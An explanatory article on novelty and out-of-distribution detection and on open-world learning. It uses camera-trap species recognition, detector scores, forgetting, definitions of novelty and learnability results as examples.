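# Novelty and Out-of-Distribution Detection as a Trigger for Learning

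## How detecting an unfamiliar input can start learning

Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is the task of recognising inputs unlike anything in a machine-learning model's training data. Engineers mostly use it as a safeguard. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) describes how a system can pass an unusual input to a person or fall back on a more cautious policy. Some systems, called open-world learners, also learn from the new inputs they detect. Researchers have built them for image recognition, game-playing agents and dialogue.

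Ecologists leave motion-triggered cameras, called camera traps, in the field to record wildlife. Suppose that one camera's classifier can label fifty species, and that leopards, which are not among them, move into the area. A conventional classifier makes a closed-world assumption, which means it treats every photograph as showing one of the species it can label. It has one output for each species and picks the highest, so it labels a leopard as one of the fifty, perhaps the serval, a smaller spotted cat. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) use a new species in wildlife images as an example of this failure in *Introduction to open-world AI*. They would prefer a system that first detects the new class and then adapts its model to tell that class from the others.

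In *Scout*, Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan (2026) replayed recordings from 30 camera sites to six systems with a fixed list of ten species. All six scored 0% on the other species. Overall accuracy barely reflected this failure. At the Serengeti sites, a classifier running on the camera's own hardware got 70.1% of all images right, compared with 75.1% of the images of its ten species, because the other species made up only a small share of the photographs.

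Lengthening a classifier's list of species to cover unfamiliar animals can make it less accurate. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) expanded the list at each camera from the species expected there to all 1,096 classes in their data. Every model they tested did worse, since more of the candidates now looked alike. SpeciesNet, a classifier with more than 2,000 labels, scored 93.7% in the Serengeti, whose sites are in its training data, but 69.2% at the Nkhotakota sites, which are not, although its list includes every species in the test. These results make it appealing to start a camera with a short list and extend it when something unfamiliar appears.

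### The loop from detection to learning

Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition. Their system consists of a recogniser that can return "unknown" as well as the name of a class, a process that labels the unknowns, and a learning function that adds the newly labelled classes to the recogniser. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, inserted a stage between flagging and learning, in which the system decides which unknowns are worth keeping. For the leopard, the combined loop runs like this:

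1. Score the input. The model converts the photograph into a list of numbers that summarises its appearance, and the novelty detector computes from them how unfamiliar the photograph is. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, compare the input with each known class and keep the smallest result, so that with fifty species the score is min(d₁, …, d₅₀), where each d measures the distance to one species. If the serval is the leopard's nearest neighbour, the leopard's score is its distance from the serval.
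2. Flag it. When the score reaches a threshold, which the designers usually fix beforehand, the detector flags the photograph as new. Otherwise the classifier gives it one of the fifty names.
3. Hold it in a buffer. A flagged photograph may show a leopard, or it may show a zebra in bad light, and a single picture is seldom enough to train on. The buffer stores flagged inputs until there is enough evidence. Jafarzadeh and colleagues also provide an "ignore set" for flagged inputs that the system should drop.
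4. Group or label it. A person can look through the buffer and write "leopard". Alternatively, a clustering algorithm can group photographs that resemble each other and give the group a pseudo-label, meaning a label that no person has confirmed. "Class 51" is enough for recognising the animal again, though not for telling an ecologist what it is.
5. Update the model. The classifier gains a fifty-first output and trains on the leopard photographs. A rule called the trigger decides when the flags justify this step, and an operator may insist on approving it.
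6. Recognise the class next time. The next leopard should score as familiar and receive the right label.

People most often take part by labelling new inputs. Bendale and Boult wrote that every step should ideally be automatic, but they assumed that people would supply the labels. The person need not be an expert. Liu and colleagues describe a robot that greets hotel guests. When it meets an unfamiliar guest, it asks their name, takes some pictures and trains on them with the name as the label. Some new inputs are not worth learning. In the same example, a stranger without luggage is probably not a guest, so the robot does not need to recognise that person again.

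In *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 26 categories of camera-trap photographs from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique, then gave it a second batch that included 15 new categories. The model was confident about 78.7% of the batch, and its own labels for those photographs were used as pseudo-labels in the next round of training. It flagged the other 21.3% for people to label. The flagged photographs included 75.7% of those from new categories, so about a quarter of the new-category photographs entered training with the label of an existing category. Even so, the updated model averaged 77.2% accuracy across the 41 categories, slightly better than the 75.8% of a conventional model that used human labels for the whole batch. This result can't be attributed to pseudo-labels alone, because the updated model also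 used a technique for balancing rare and common species.

In later photographs from the same park, the detector flagged 4 of 5 images of leopards, which had recolonised the area, and 20 of 24 images of African wild dogs, which conservationists had reintroduced. Two experts also checked 1,000 of the labels that the system had accepted without review and found 88.6% of them correct. Miao and colleagues recommend repeating such checks periodically so that high-confidence errors do not spread through successive rounds of training.

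Scout, built by Rastikerdar and colleagues, runs the loop without human involvement. A small classifier on the camera has an extra output that scores each photograph between 0 and 1. Scout sends any photograph that scores 0.5 or more to GPT-5, a large vision-language model in the cloud, which names the animal. If the camera's classifier already covers that species, the flag was a mistake, so Scout corrects the label and leaves the classifier unchanged. If the species is new to the whole system, Scout downloads up to 250 public images of it without waiting for a buffer to fill, pastes the animals onto empty frames from the site, retrains the classifier and sends it back to the camera. In one recorded stream, the camera's classifier recognised the same species six hours later.

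On species outside the initial ten, Scout reached between 53.7% and 59.1% accuracy in the three regions. Sending every photograph to GPT-5, its teacher model, gave between 56.5% and 65.1%, so Scout achieved most of GPT-5's accuracy. In the New Hampshire data, much of the remaining gap came from rare species that the detector never flagged. These appeared 3 times on average, compared with 20 for the species that Scout discovered.

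### Measuring the flag

A known, or in-distribution (ID), input comes from the classes or situations that the system has already learned, and a new input comes from outside them. The detector can mistake a known input for a new one or a new input for a known one, and researchers use two standard measures to summarize how often this happens. The examples below all use invented numbers. The camera has taken 100 photographs of the fifty species it knows and 20 of leopards, which are new to it.

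- The score is the detector's number for one input, and the threshold is the value at which it raises a flag. Illustration: the threshold is 0.7. A zebra that scores 0.2 passes as known, and a leopard that scores 0.9 gets a flag.
- A false alarm is a known input that the detector flags as new. Illustration: 5 of the 100 photographs of known species score above 0.7. The false-alarm rate is 5%.
- A miss is a new input that the detector accepts as known. Illustration: 6 of the 20 leopard photographs score below 0.7. The miss rate is 30%.
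- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random new input looks less familiar to the detector than a random known one, with half credit for ties. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Illustration: two known photographs score 0.2 and 0.6, and two leopards score 0.5 and 0.9. The leopard has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.
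- FPR95 is the share of new inputs that the detector accepts as known when its threshold accepts 95% of known inputs. Illustration: the threshold of 0.7 accepts 95 of the 100 known photographs and 6 of the 20 leopards. FPR95 is 30%.

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a camera in the field has to use one. FPR95 fixes a threshold, but its name is ambiguous. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and what counts as a false positive depends on which inputs a researcher calls positive. The definition above comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey of detection methods for network-structured data, and makes FPR95 a miss rate. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, get the same quantity by calling known inputs positive. Hendrycks and colleagues call new inputs positive, so their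 FPR95 is the share of known inputs that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the new ones.

The two conventions can give similar figures that look like a replication but measure different errors. Both papers tested the same simple detector, which uses the classifier's highest class probability as its score, on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Liang and colleagues (2017) report an FPR95 of 34.7% for one set of new images, meaning that the detector missed about a third of them. Hendrycks and colleagues (2018) report 34.9% as an average over several sets, but their figure means that the detector wrongly flagged about a third of the known images.

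Later work has not settled the matter. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats new inputs as positive but fixes its 95% rate on the known ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), which tests detectors on agents that act over time, treats anomalies as positive and counts the clean inputs that are flagged. In SAIL-ON, a US defence research programme described by Holder and colleagues, a false positive is a report of novelty before any has occurred. A paper that reports a false positive rate therefore needs to state which error it counts. AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the two labels and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.

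When Scout misses a new species, it labels the species as a familiar one, and the cloud model never teaches the camera to recognize it. A false alarm wastes only the energy of an upload, because the cloud model checks each flag before the classifier changes. In a loop without that check, a false alarm can also cause an update.

### What an update can cost

Adding a fifty-first species to a classifier is a case of class-incremental learning, in which a model learns new classes in successive batches and must still tell all the classes apart. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives the example of an agent that learns about cats and dogs first and cows and horses later, and then has to distinguish a cat from a cow although it never trained on the two together. Neural networks do this badly because all the classes share the same internal weights. Training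 only on leopards changes those weights to recognize leopards, and without zebra images in the data, the network can lose its ability to recognize zebras. This loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a network that learned ten classes at a time ended at 7.7% accuracy, compared with 49.8% for the same network trained on all hundred together.

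The usual protection is replay, which mixes stored or generated examples of old classes into each new round of training. With 100 stored images per class, replay raised the 7.7% to 37.6%. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning*, split the same hundred classes into batches of different sizes. Plain training ended at 4.55% accuracy when classes arrived five at a time, 9.06% at ten and 16.96% at twenty. Each figure is just under the final batch's share of the classes (5%, 10% and 20%), which is the highest possible score for a network that remembered only that batch. Replaying summaries of the old classes raised the results to 31.64%, 37.06% and 43.10%, but accuracy was still lower when the same material was split into more updates.

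Average accuracy also hides which classes a model forgets. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) examined individual classes in models that already used replay. In 12% of the updates, the model heavily forgot the worst-affected class but did slightly better on the least-affected class than when it first learned it. A camera could learn to recognize leopards and keep almost the same average accuracy while losing its ability to recognize servals.

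In these experiments, every update at least added real classes. If a zebra in bad light is wrongly flagged as a new species, the resulting update exposes the fifty old species to the same kind of loss and adds nothing. Whether an open-world learner gets better or worse with use therefore depends on how reliable the flag is and what happens to the learned model when the flag is wrong.

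## What counts as new

To count a detector's false alarms and misses, researchers need a definition of "new". Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, point out that a thing is new only in comparison with something else. Researchers may compare an input with the training data, the model's internal features, an agent's assumptions about the world or what a task requires. The same photograph can count as new under one of these comparisons but not under another.

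### New compared with what

Most definitions start from the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image detectors. They treat the training data as samples from a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct label. A second distribution is out-of-distribution if some set of pairs has nearly all of its probability but almost none of the training distribution's. Photographs of cars are out-of-distribution for an animal classifier, because pairs with the label "car" never occur in its training distribution. For image classifiers, they also use a simpler rule, which counts an input as new if its correct label is not among the labels the classifier was trained to assign.

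It is often unclear whether a single input belongs to the training distribution. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps. Their classifier got 93.7% of the originals right, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the pictures grew brighter. These figures don't show at which step the pictures stop being in-distribution. In the researchers' view, only the training examples themselves are unambiguously known.

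One proposal is to judge an input by whether the model gets it right. If f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the correct one, the model's scope is the set of inputs for which f(x) = Ω(x), and a monitor should flag everything else. This definition is unambiguous, but it defines error rather than novelty. An overexposed photograph of a cat that the classifier still recognises may be outside the training distribution, yet it is within the model's scope. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) calls such inputs "in-task". An ordinary photograph that the classifier mislabels is in-distribution but out of scope. Under both definitions, the monitor should flag a leopard, because the classifier has no label for it.

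Many detectors count an input as new when its features, the numbers that summarise it inside the model, lie far from those of the training data. These detectors can miss obvious differences. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, for which it had no label. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two had similar features, and a distance-based detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

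For agents that act, researchers often define novelty relative to the agent's beliefs. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) gives the definition used in SAIL-ON, where a novelty is a situation that violates implicit or explicit assumptions in the agent's model of the external world. A working group in the programme sorted novelties into eight types, from new objects to new events. Chadwick and colleagues imagine an agent whose model limits missiles to a range of 50 km. A missile that flies 51 km is technically new to this agent, although anyone would expect such a small variation. They also describe a simulated mission in which the enemy's missile range increases substantially. The agent doesn't recognise the change and keeps sending assets, which the missiles destroy. The AI researcher Pat Langley instead defines novelty as a transformation of the environment, regardless of what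 the agent assumes.

Calling an agent's situation out-of-distribution does not specify what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several things that can change: the starting conditions, how the agent observes its surroundings, the effects of its actions, and the rewards.

What is new also changes with time. Jafarzadeh and colleagues index the sets of known and unknown classes by time, so leopards move from the unknown set to the known set once the system has learned them. Foundation models complicate this because developers train them on very broad data and then train them further in stages. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) defines an input as new relative to a training stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. Outsiders often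 can't check this for the first stage because developers keep the data private. In Scout, a species could be new to the small classifier on the camera but not to GPT-5.

### New classes and new appearances

Semantic novelty is a class, object or rule that the system has never learned. Covariate shift is a familiar class with an unfamiliar appearance. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes covariate shift as a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs, while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic novelty and covariate shift as independent axes, so an input can show either or both. For a system trained on daytime images without bicycles, a bicycle in daylight is semantic novelty, a familiar object at night is covariate shift, and a bicycle at night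 is both.

Most research on OOD detection aims to flag only semantic novelty, meaning new classes. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as known, because a classifier should still label it a dog. But according to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), existing detectors relied mostly on covariate shift, such as a change in image style. This worked when the new classes came from pictures in a very different style, but performance dropped significantly when the test included restyled pictures of known classes. A detector can therefore score highly on a benchmark by detecting changes in style, which is much easier than detecting new classes.

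Some applications call for flagging covariate shift. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of medical image classification, where designers may want a model to make predictions only for inputs just like its training data. The model should then flag a scan from an unfamiliar machine, even if the scan shows a familiar disease.

Researchers also divide semantic novelty into near and far. The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) defines near novelty as data that differs from the known data only in its classes, and far novelty as data that also has an obviously different style. For a camera trained to recognize servals, a leopard is near novelty. In version 1.5, the near group for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 includes small photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far group includes handwritten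 digits and textures.

This division is harder to draw when a classifier knows many classes. For the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Zhang and colleagues found no clear division by meaning, so they grouped the new datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Near" then means "hard to detect", so detectors do worse on near datasets by definition. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) instead measures how likely a group of classifiers is to mistake the new inputs for known classes, a measure that doesn't depend on the detectors.

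### Outliers, uncertainty, surprise and ignorance

An outlier is an input that differs markedly from most others in a collection. Li and colleagues note that it may come from a sparse part of the training distribution, so an outlier can occur without any shift in that distribution. An albino zebra, for example, is an outlier among zebras but still belongs to the zebra class. By contrast, leopards could become the most common animal in a camera's images and still be new to a classifier that wasn't trained on them. Yang and colleagues explain that outlier detection examines a whole collection at once and treats the majority as normal, whereas novelty detection compares later inputs with an earlier training set.

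Uncertainty between known labels differs from novelty. A classifier may be unsure which of two known species a photograph shows because grass hides half the animal. Li and colleagues studied ImageNet photographs containing several objects, for which more than one label could be right. Models were less certain about these photographs than about other known ones, and detectors that used this uncertainty separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only around 0.6. Conversely, a classifier trained on cats and dogs can confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane shares the features that distinguish one animal from the other.

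Surprise is a measure of how improbable an event was. Information theory defines it as −log₂ p, where p is the probability a model assigned to the event beforehand. Rolling a double six with two dice has probability 1/36, or about 5.2 bits of surprise, but a player who understands dice learns nothing new from it. Gamage and colleagues mention a Monopoly simulator that can add more dice. An extra die changes the rules even if the first roll is an unsurprising total of eight. Repeated surprise can still be evidence of novelty, since a model whose predictions keep failing probably has a wrong assumption.

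A language model can also lack a fact it needs to answer an ordinary question, such as when a small museum opened. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm* counts such gaps as a form of OOD, even though the question may look familiar.

### Novelty in the world, the observation and the agent

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, bring several of these comparisons into one framework. The world is in some state w, and a "perceptual operator" P, meaning the sensors and any processing outside the agent, turns it into an observation x = P(w). E is the record of every world state the agent has experienced, whether or not the agent remembers it. Two functions measure dissimilarity for a given task. D_w compares states of the world and D_o compares them as P presents them. Each has a threshold, δ_w or δ_o. For a new state w′, the definitions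 are:

- World novelty: the smallest D_w(w, w′) over all w in E is greater than δ_w. Only an oracle with access to the full record and the true measure can establish this.
- Observation novelty: the smallest D_o(w, w′) over all w in E is greater than δ_o.
- Agent novelty: the agent can't match the observation to any of its internal states, or it assigns the observation to a special state for novel inputs. A confident but wrong match doesn't count.

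A leopard that the camera flags is new in all three senses, which Boult and colleagues call "unanimous" novelty. If the classifier labels the leopard a serval, the novelty is "ignored". If a new species looks exactly like a known one on camera, the novelty is "imperceptible", and the agent can't react to it directly. Novelty is "faux" when the world has not changed but the observation or the agent's response suggests that it has, for example when a transmission glitch corrupts the picture of a familiar scene.

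The framework uses regret to judge whether a novelty matters, because dissimilarity alone doesn't show this. Regret is the extra loss an agent incurs by not taking the best action. If the agent takes action a and the best action was a*, regret is ℓ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a*), where ℓ is the loss. An evaluator can calculate regret only after the agent has acted.

Boult and colleagues tried these measures on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They took an agent that was optimal in the normal world and changed the world without letting the agent adapt. Changing the strength of its pushes made the world measurably dissimilar, but within a reasonable range the agent performed just as well. Changes in gravity and pole length were also harmless. A constant sideways force hurt performance because it changed which push was correct. The agent has something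 to learn only when its regret is positive, and can otherwise ignore the novelty. When the sideways force exceeded the agent's own push, the pole fell whatever the agent did, but this failure carries no regret because the best action fails too.

A novelty with minimal regret is "managed". Boult and colleagues call a novelty a "nuisance" when the regret calculated from the world differs significantly from the regret calculated from observations. This is not the same as a managed novelty, although Chadwick and colleagues suggest the term "nuisance" for their 51 km missile. Suppose CartPole contained a second, invisible cart that never touched the first. A change in the second cart would be imperceptible and managed. If the task also rewarded the agent for detecting the change, the novelty would become a nuisance, because the score would depend on something the agent could not observe. Boult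 and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid such cases or allow for them in their metrics.

### Hard cases

A sketch of a zebra is an example of covariate shift, so by the usual definition it is known, though many detectors would flag it. If the system needs to recognise sketches, it should learn this one as another picture of a zebra, because adding an output for "sketched zebra" would split a class it already has.

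An unfamiliar breed of dog is new to a classifier that labels breeds, but not to one whose label is just "dog". Similarly, Yang and colleagues describe a hot-dog detector that should ideally treat French and American hot dogs as one class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection* defines an image's category as a function of its semantic attributes, so breed matters only if that function uses it.

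A detector that compares raw pixels would flag every frame of television static, because static never repeats, and a system that learned from every flag would never stop training. In Boult and colleagues' framework, distinct states can have zero dissimilarity if they are equivalent for the task, so with a suitable measure only the first frame would count as new. There is also no regret to learn from if no action would have worked better, so the agent could ignore static because it has nothing to gain by learning to predict the next frame.

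The last case is a familiar-looking input whose correct label has changed. Suppose a camera labels each photograph "alert" or "ignore" according to a list of protected species, and the authorities add zebras to the list. The simpler rule of Zhang and colleagues counts zebra photographs as known, because zebras look the same as before and "alert" is an existing label. Their formal definition counts the photographs as new, because the training data never paired a zebra with "alert". In the terms of Boult and colleagues, this could be an imperceptible world novelty with high regret. A detector that receives only the photograph cannot detect the change, so the system needs feedback on its answers.

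Whether an input is new is therefore a separate question from whether it is worth learning from. A novelty detector estimates the input's row in this table, but the decision to learn depends on its column.

| | Worth learning | Not worth learning |
|---|---|---|
| **New** | Leopards that have settled in the area | Television static |
| **Known** | Zebras in fog that the classifier keeps mislabelling | Another clear photograph of a zebra that it labels correctly |

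## How detectors score unfamiliarity, and what limits them

Most novelty detectors compute their score from a trained classifier. They can use its features, written z below, or its logits, the outputs it computes from those features, one per class. Other detectors use a separate model of the images themselves.

### The main scores

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the classifier's confidence in its answer. With logits f₁, …, f_K, the softmax formula gives class i the probability pᵢ = e^(fᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ), and the score is the largest of these probabilities. The detector flags low values, on the assumption that a classifier will be unsure about something it has no label for.
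- Energy combines the logits without turning them into probabilities: E = −log Σⱼ e^(fⱼ). Large logits give low energy, and the detector flags high energy. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed this score because training lowers the energy of known examples. Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5.
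- Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies: min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c). Here μ_c is the average of class c and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the normal variation. Illustration: if one feature typically varies by 2 units and another by 0.5, a deviation of 2 units adds (2/2)² = 1 to the score in the first and (2/0.5)² = 16 in the second.
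- Nearest-neighbour distance is r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training example. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) first scales every list of features to length one. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, this one doesn't assume that each class forms a bell-shaped cluster.
- Generative likelihood needs no classifier. A generative model estimates p(x), the probability density of the images themselves, and the detector flags images with a low value.

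Likelihood can fail badly, though it sounds like the most direct of these measures. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model needed 3.46 bits per dimension to encode the CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.39 for the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the house numbers scored as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 test images. Two other families of generative model behaved the same way.

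Better density estimates won't necessarily fix this. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is new is proportional to p(x|new)/p(x), and p(x) alone does not determine that ratio. Li and colleagues give an example in which known inputs come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and new inputs from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The exact density of the known inputs scores −3 and 3 as equally unfamiliar, although −3 is far more likely to be known, and gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left ranks the inputs correctly and gives 0.92, the best possible.

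### A three-class example

The table gives invented logits for a camera whose classifier has three labels. The leopard is new.

| Illustration | Zebra logit | Serval logit | Buffalo logit | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra in daylight | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.9995 | −10.0 |
| Zebra at dusk | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.499 | −6.7 |
| Leopard | 0 | 5 | −1 | 0.991 | −5.0 |

For the leopard, the exponentials are e⁰ = 1, e⁵ = 148.4 and e⁻¹ = 0.4, which add up to 149.8. MSP is 148.4/149.8 = 0.991, and energy is −log 149.8 = −5.0. The leopard resembles a serval only weakly, but it resembles the other two animals even less, so the classifier is 99% confident. If the detector flags any MSP below 0.9, it accepts the leopard and flags the zebra at dusk. An energy threshold of −6 gets all three right, but energy would also fail if the leopard's serval logit were 10.

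Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier gave a house number a softmax confidence of 0.99 and a known image 1.0, but the two images' energies were further apart, at −7.11 and −11.19. Across six datasets of new images, switching from softmax confidence (MSP) to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, so much of the benefit came at the threshold that FPR95 uses.

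### Why a classifier's scores can miss new classes

Li and colleagues argue that scores computed from a classifier measure the wrong thing, and that no adjustment to the formula can fully correct this. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier for telling its own classes apart. It has no reason to learn features that don't help with this.
2. The detector has only those features, or logits computed from them. If a new class has the same features as a known one, no score computed from them can separate the two.
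3. Even when the features differ, a distance score measures how unusual they are, and a logit score measures how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to assign.
4. Known inputs can have unusual features or uncertain labels, and new inputs can have neither. The scores therefore don't measure whether an input comes from the training distribution.

The second step explains why the Mahalanobis score was barely better than chance at detecting dogs when the network was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, even though it classified those three classes with 95% accuracy.

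To find out how much of the error comes from missing features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell known images from new ones, using features from four networks trained on ImageNet. They call the classifier an oracle because it sees examples of the new images in advance, which a real detector does not. On difficult datasets, even the oracle could not separate the two cleanly. The researchers call its remaining error irreducible, but the limit applies to linear classifiers, and a more flexible one might do better.

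The features also contained information that the Mahalanobis score did not use well. When the researchers used both known and new images to choose the most relevant directions in feature space, the score's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one collection of new images made detection worse on others, so designers can't simply choose them beforehand.

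Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 tests on documents, text and photographs. A linear classifier trained with labels for known and new inputs reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to known inputs matched it. An open-world learner could therefore fail to flag the first leopard it sees, even if its features are good enough for it to learn to recognise leopards from labelled examples.

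Common remedies help only partly. Outlier exposure, a technique from Hendrycks and colleagues, trains the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of extra images. In tests by Li and colleagues, it improved detection on most collections of new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes with an altered appearance. Adding an "unseen" class worked only for new inputs similar to the examples used to train that class. When the researchers trained it on cups and skyscrapers, the model recognised bottles and cans as unseen but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines, one of its known classes.

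Averaging over many plausible versions of a model doesn't solve the problem either. The versions disagree where the training data don't determine which one is right. That disagreement shrinks as examples of known classes accumulate, but having more of those examples doesn't make new classes less common.

Larger models trained on more varied data detect new inputs better because they learn more features, but progress on the difficult cases is slow. With the largest model that Li and colleagues tested, the oracle's error was still over 5% on a collection of new classes chosen to resemble ImageNet. Their argument implies that no score is guaranteed to detect new inputs, but a score can still work well when the features of new inputs happen to differ from those of known ones. How often that happens has to be measured.

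### What can be guaranteed

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect new inputs from known examples alone. If a share α of inputs is new, a detection rule h has risk R(h) = (1 − α)R_in(h) + αR_out(h), where R_in is its expected loss on known inputs and R_out its expected loss on new ones. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given n known examples, finds a rule whose expected risk is within ε(n) of the best available rule's, where ε(n) falls to zero as n grows. The same algorithm must succeed for every pair of known and new distributions under consideration.

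If known and new inputs overlap in any of those pairs, no algorithm can do this, whether performance is measured by risk or AUROC. The best decision in the overlap depends on how many new inputs fall there, and the training data contain no information about that. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be impossible even without overlap, because a region without training examples might contain new inputs or known ones that the sample happened to miss. Their result for risk covers sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is.

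Detection is learnable in some restricted cases. For detectors based on fully connected neural networks, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images qualify because each pixel takes one of a limited number of values, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a practical number of examples will be enough. Fang and colleagues also conclude that detection is learnable for images whose labels and styles both differ clearly from the known ones. They advise designing different algorithms for different situations.

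Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached more positive results by relaxing the definition. Uniform learnability requires a fixed number of examples to suffice for every pair of distributions, given a target accuracy and confidence. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must eventually stop with an accurate rule, but the number of examples may depend on the distribution. Their results are:

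| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Known and new inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a fixed distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited diameter |
| No overlap, and the known or the new inputs have a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited diameter |
| No overlap, and the known region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
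| No overlap, the known region is convex and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. The second relies on a simple algorithm that accepts an input only if it would not be new under any possibility consistent with the training examples. With a gap of τ, the algorithm accepts any input within τ of a training example, which is the same as using the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ.

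These positive results depend on assumptions that a designer can't check without seeing the new inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to satisfy such assumptions. Even if there is a gap between cats and dogs in the original photographs, a detector can't use it if the two overlap in the detector's features.

### Results on near and far benchmarks

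Detectors in 2026 still do much better on far novelty than on near novelty. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested 18 detectors on the ImageNet part of OpenOOD v1.5. The table gives AUROCs for four standard scores on two classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

| Score | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
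|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.735 | 0.860 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.624 | 0.790 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.741 | 0.790 | 0.927 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.686 | 0.903 | 0.739 | 0.907 |

The best score depends on the classifier. Mahalanobis distance is the worst of the four on ResNet-50 and the best on ViT-B/16. Energy, which improved on MSP in the original CIFAR-10 tests, does much worse than MSP on ViT-B/16. Small changes in the formula can also have a large effect. Mahalanobis++, which scales the features to length one, raised the ResNet-50 results from 0.554 to 0.747 on near novelty and from 0.741 to 0.951 on far novelty.

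Shin and Kim attribute the gap between near and far to the features that are most active for each class. A far input stands out because it mostly fails to activate the features typical of the class the model assigns it to, while a near input activates them much as a real member of the class would. Their method, PLUS, picks 16 directions in feature space for each class and measures whether the input's combination of values in those directions is normal for that class. Adding this measure to existing scores improved near AUROC in all 126 combinations of detector and classifier, so the features contained some useful information that the existing scores did not use. One of the better combinations still missed 60.8% of near inputs (FPR95).

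### Flaws in the benchmarks

Some of those apparent misses are not errors. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the collections commonly used as new inputs for ImageNet classifiers. The share showing objects from ImageNet's thousand classes was 59.5% in Places, 57.0% in Species, 41.6% in SSB-hard and 25.6% in Textures, but only 2.5% in a collection of plants from iNaturalist.

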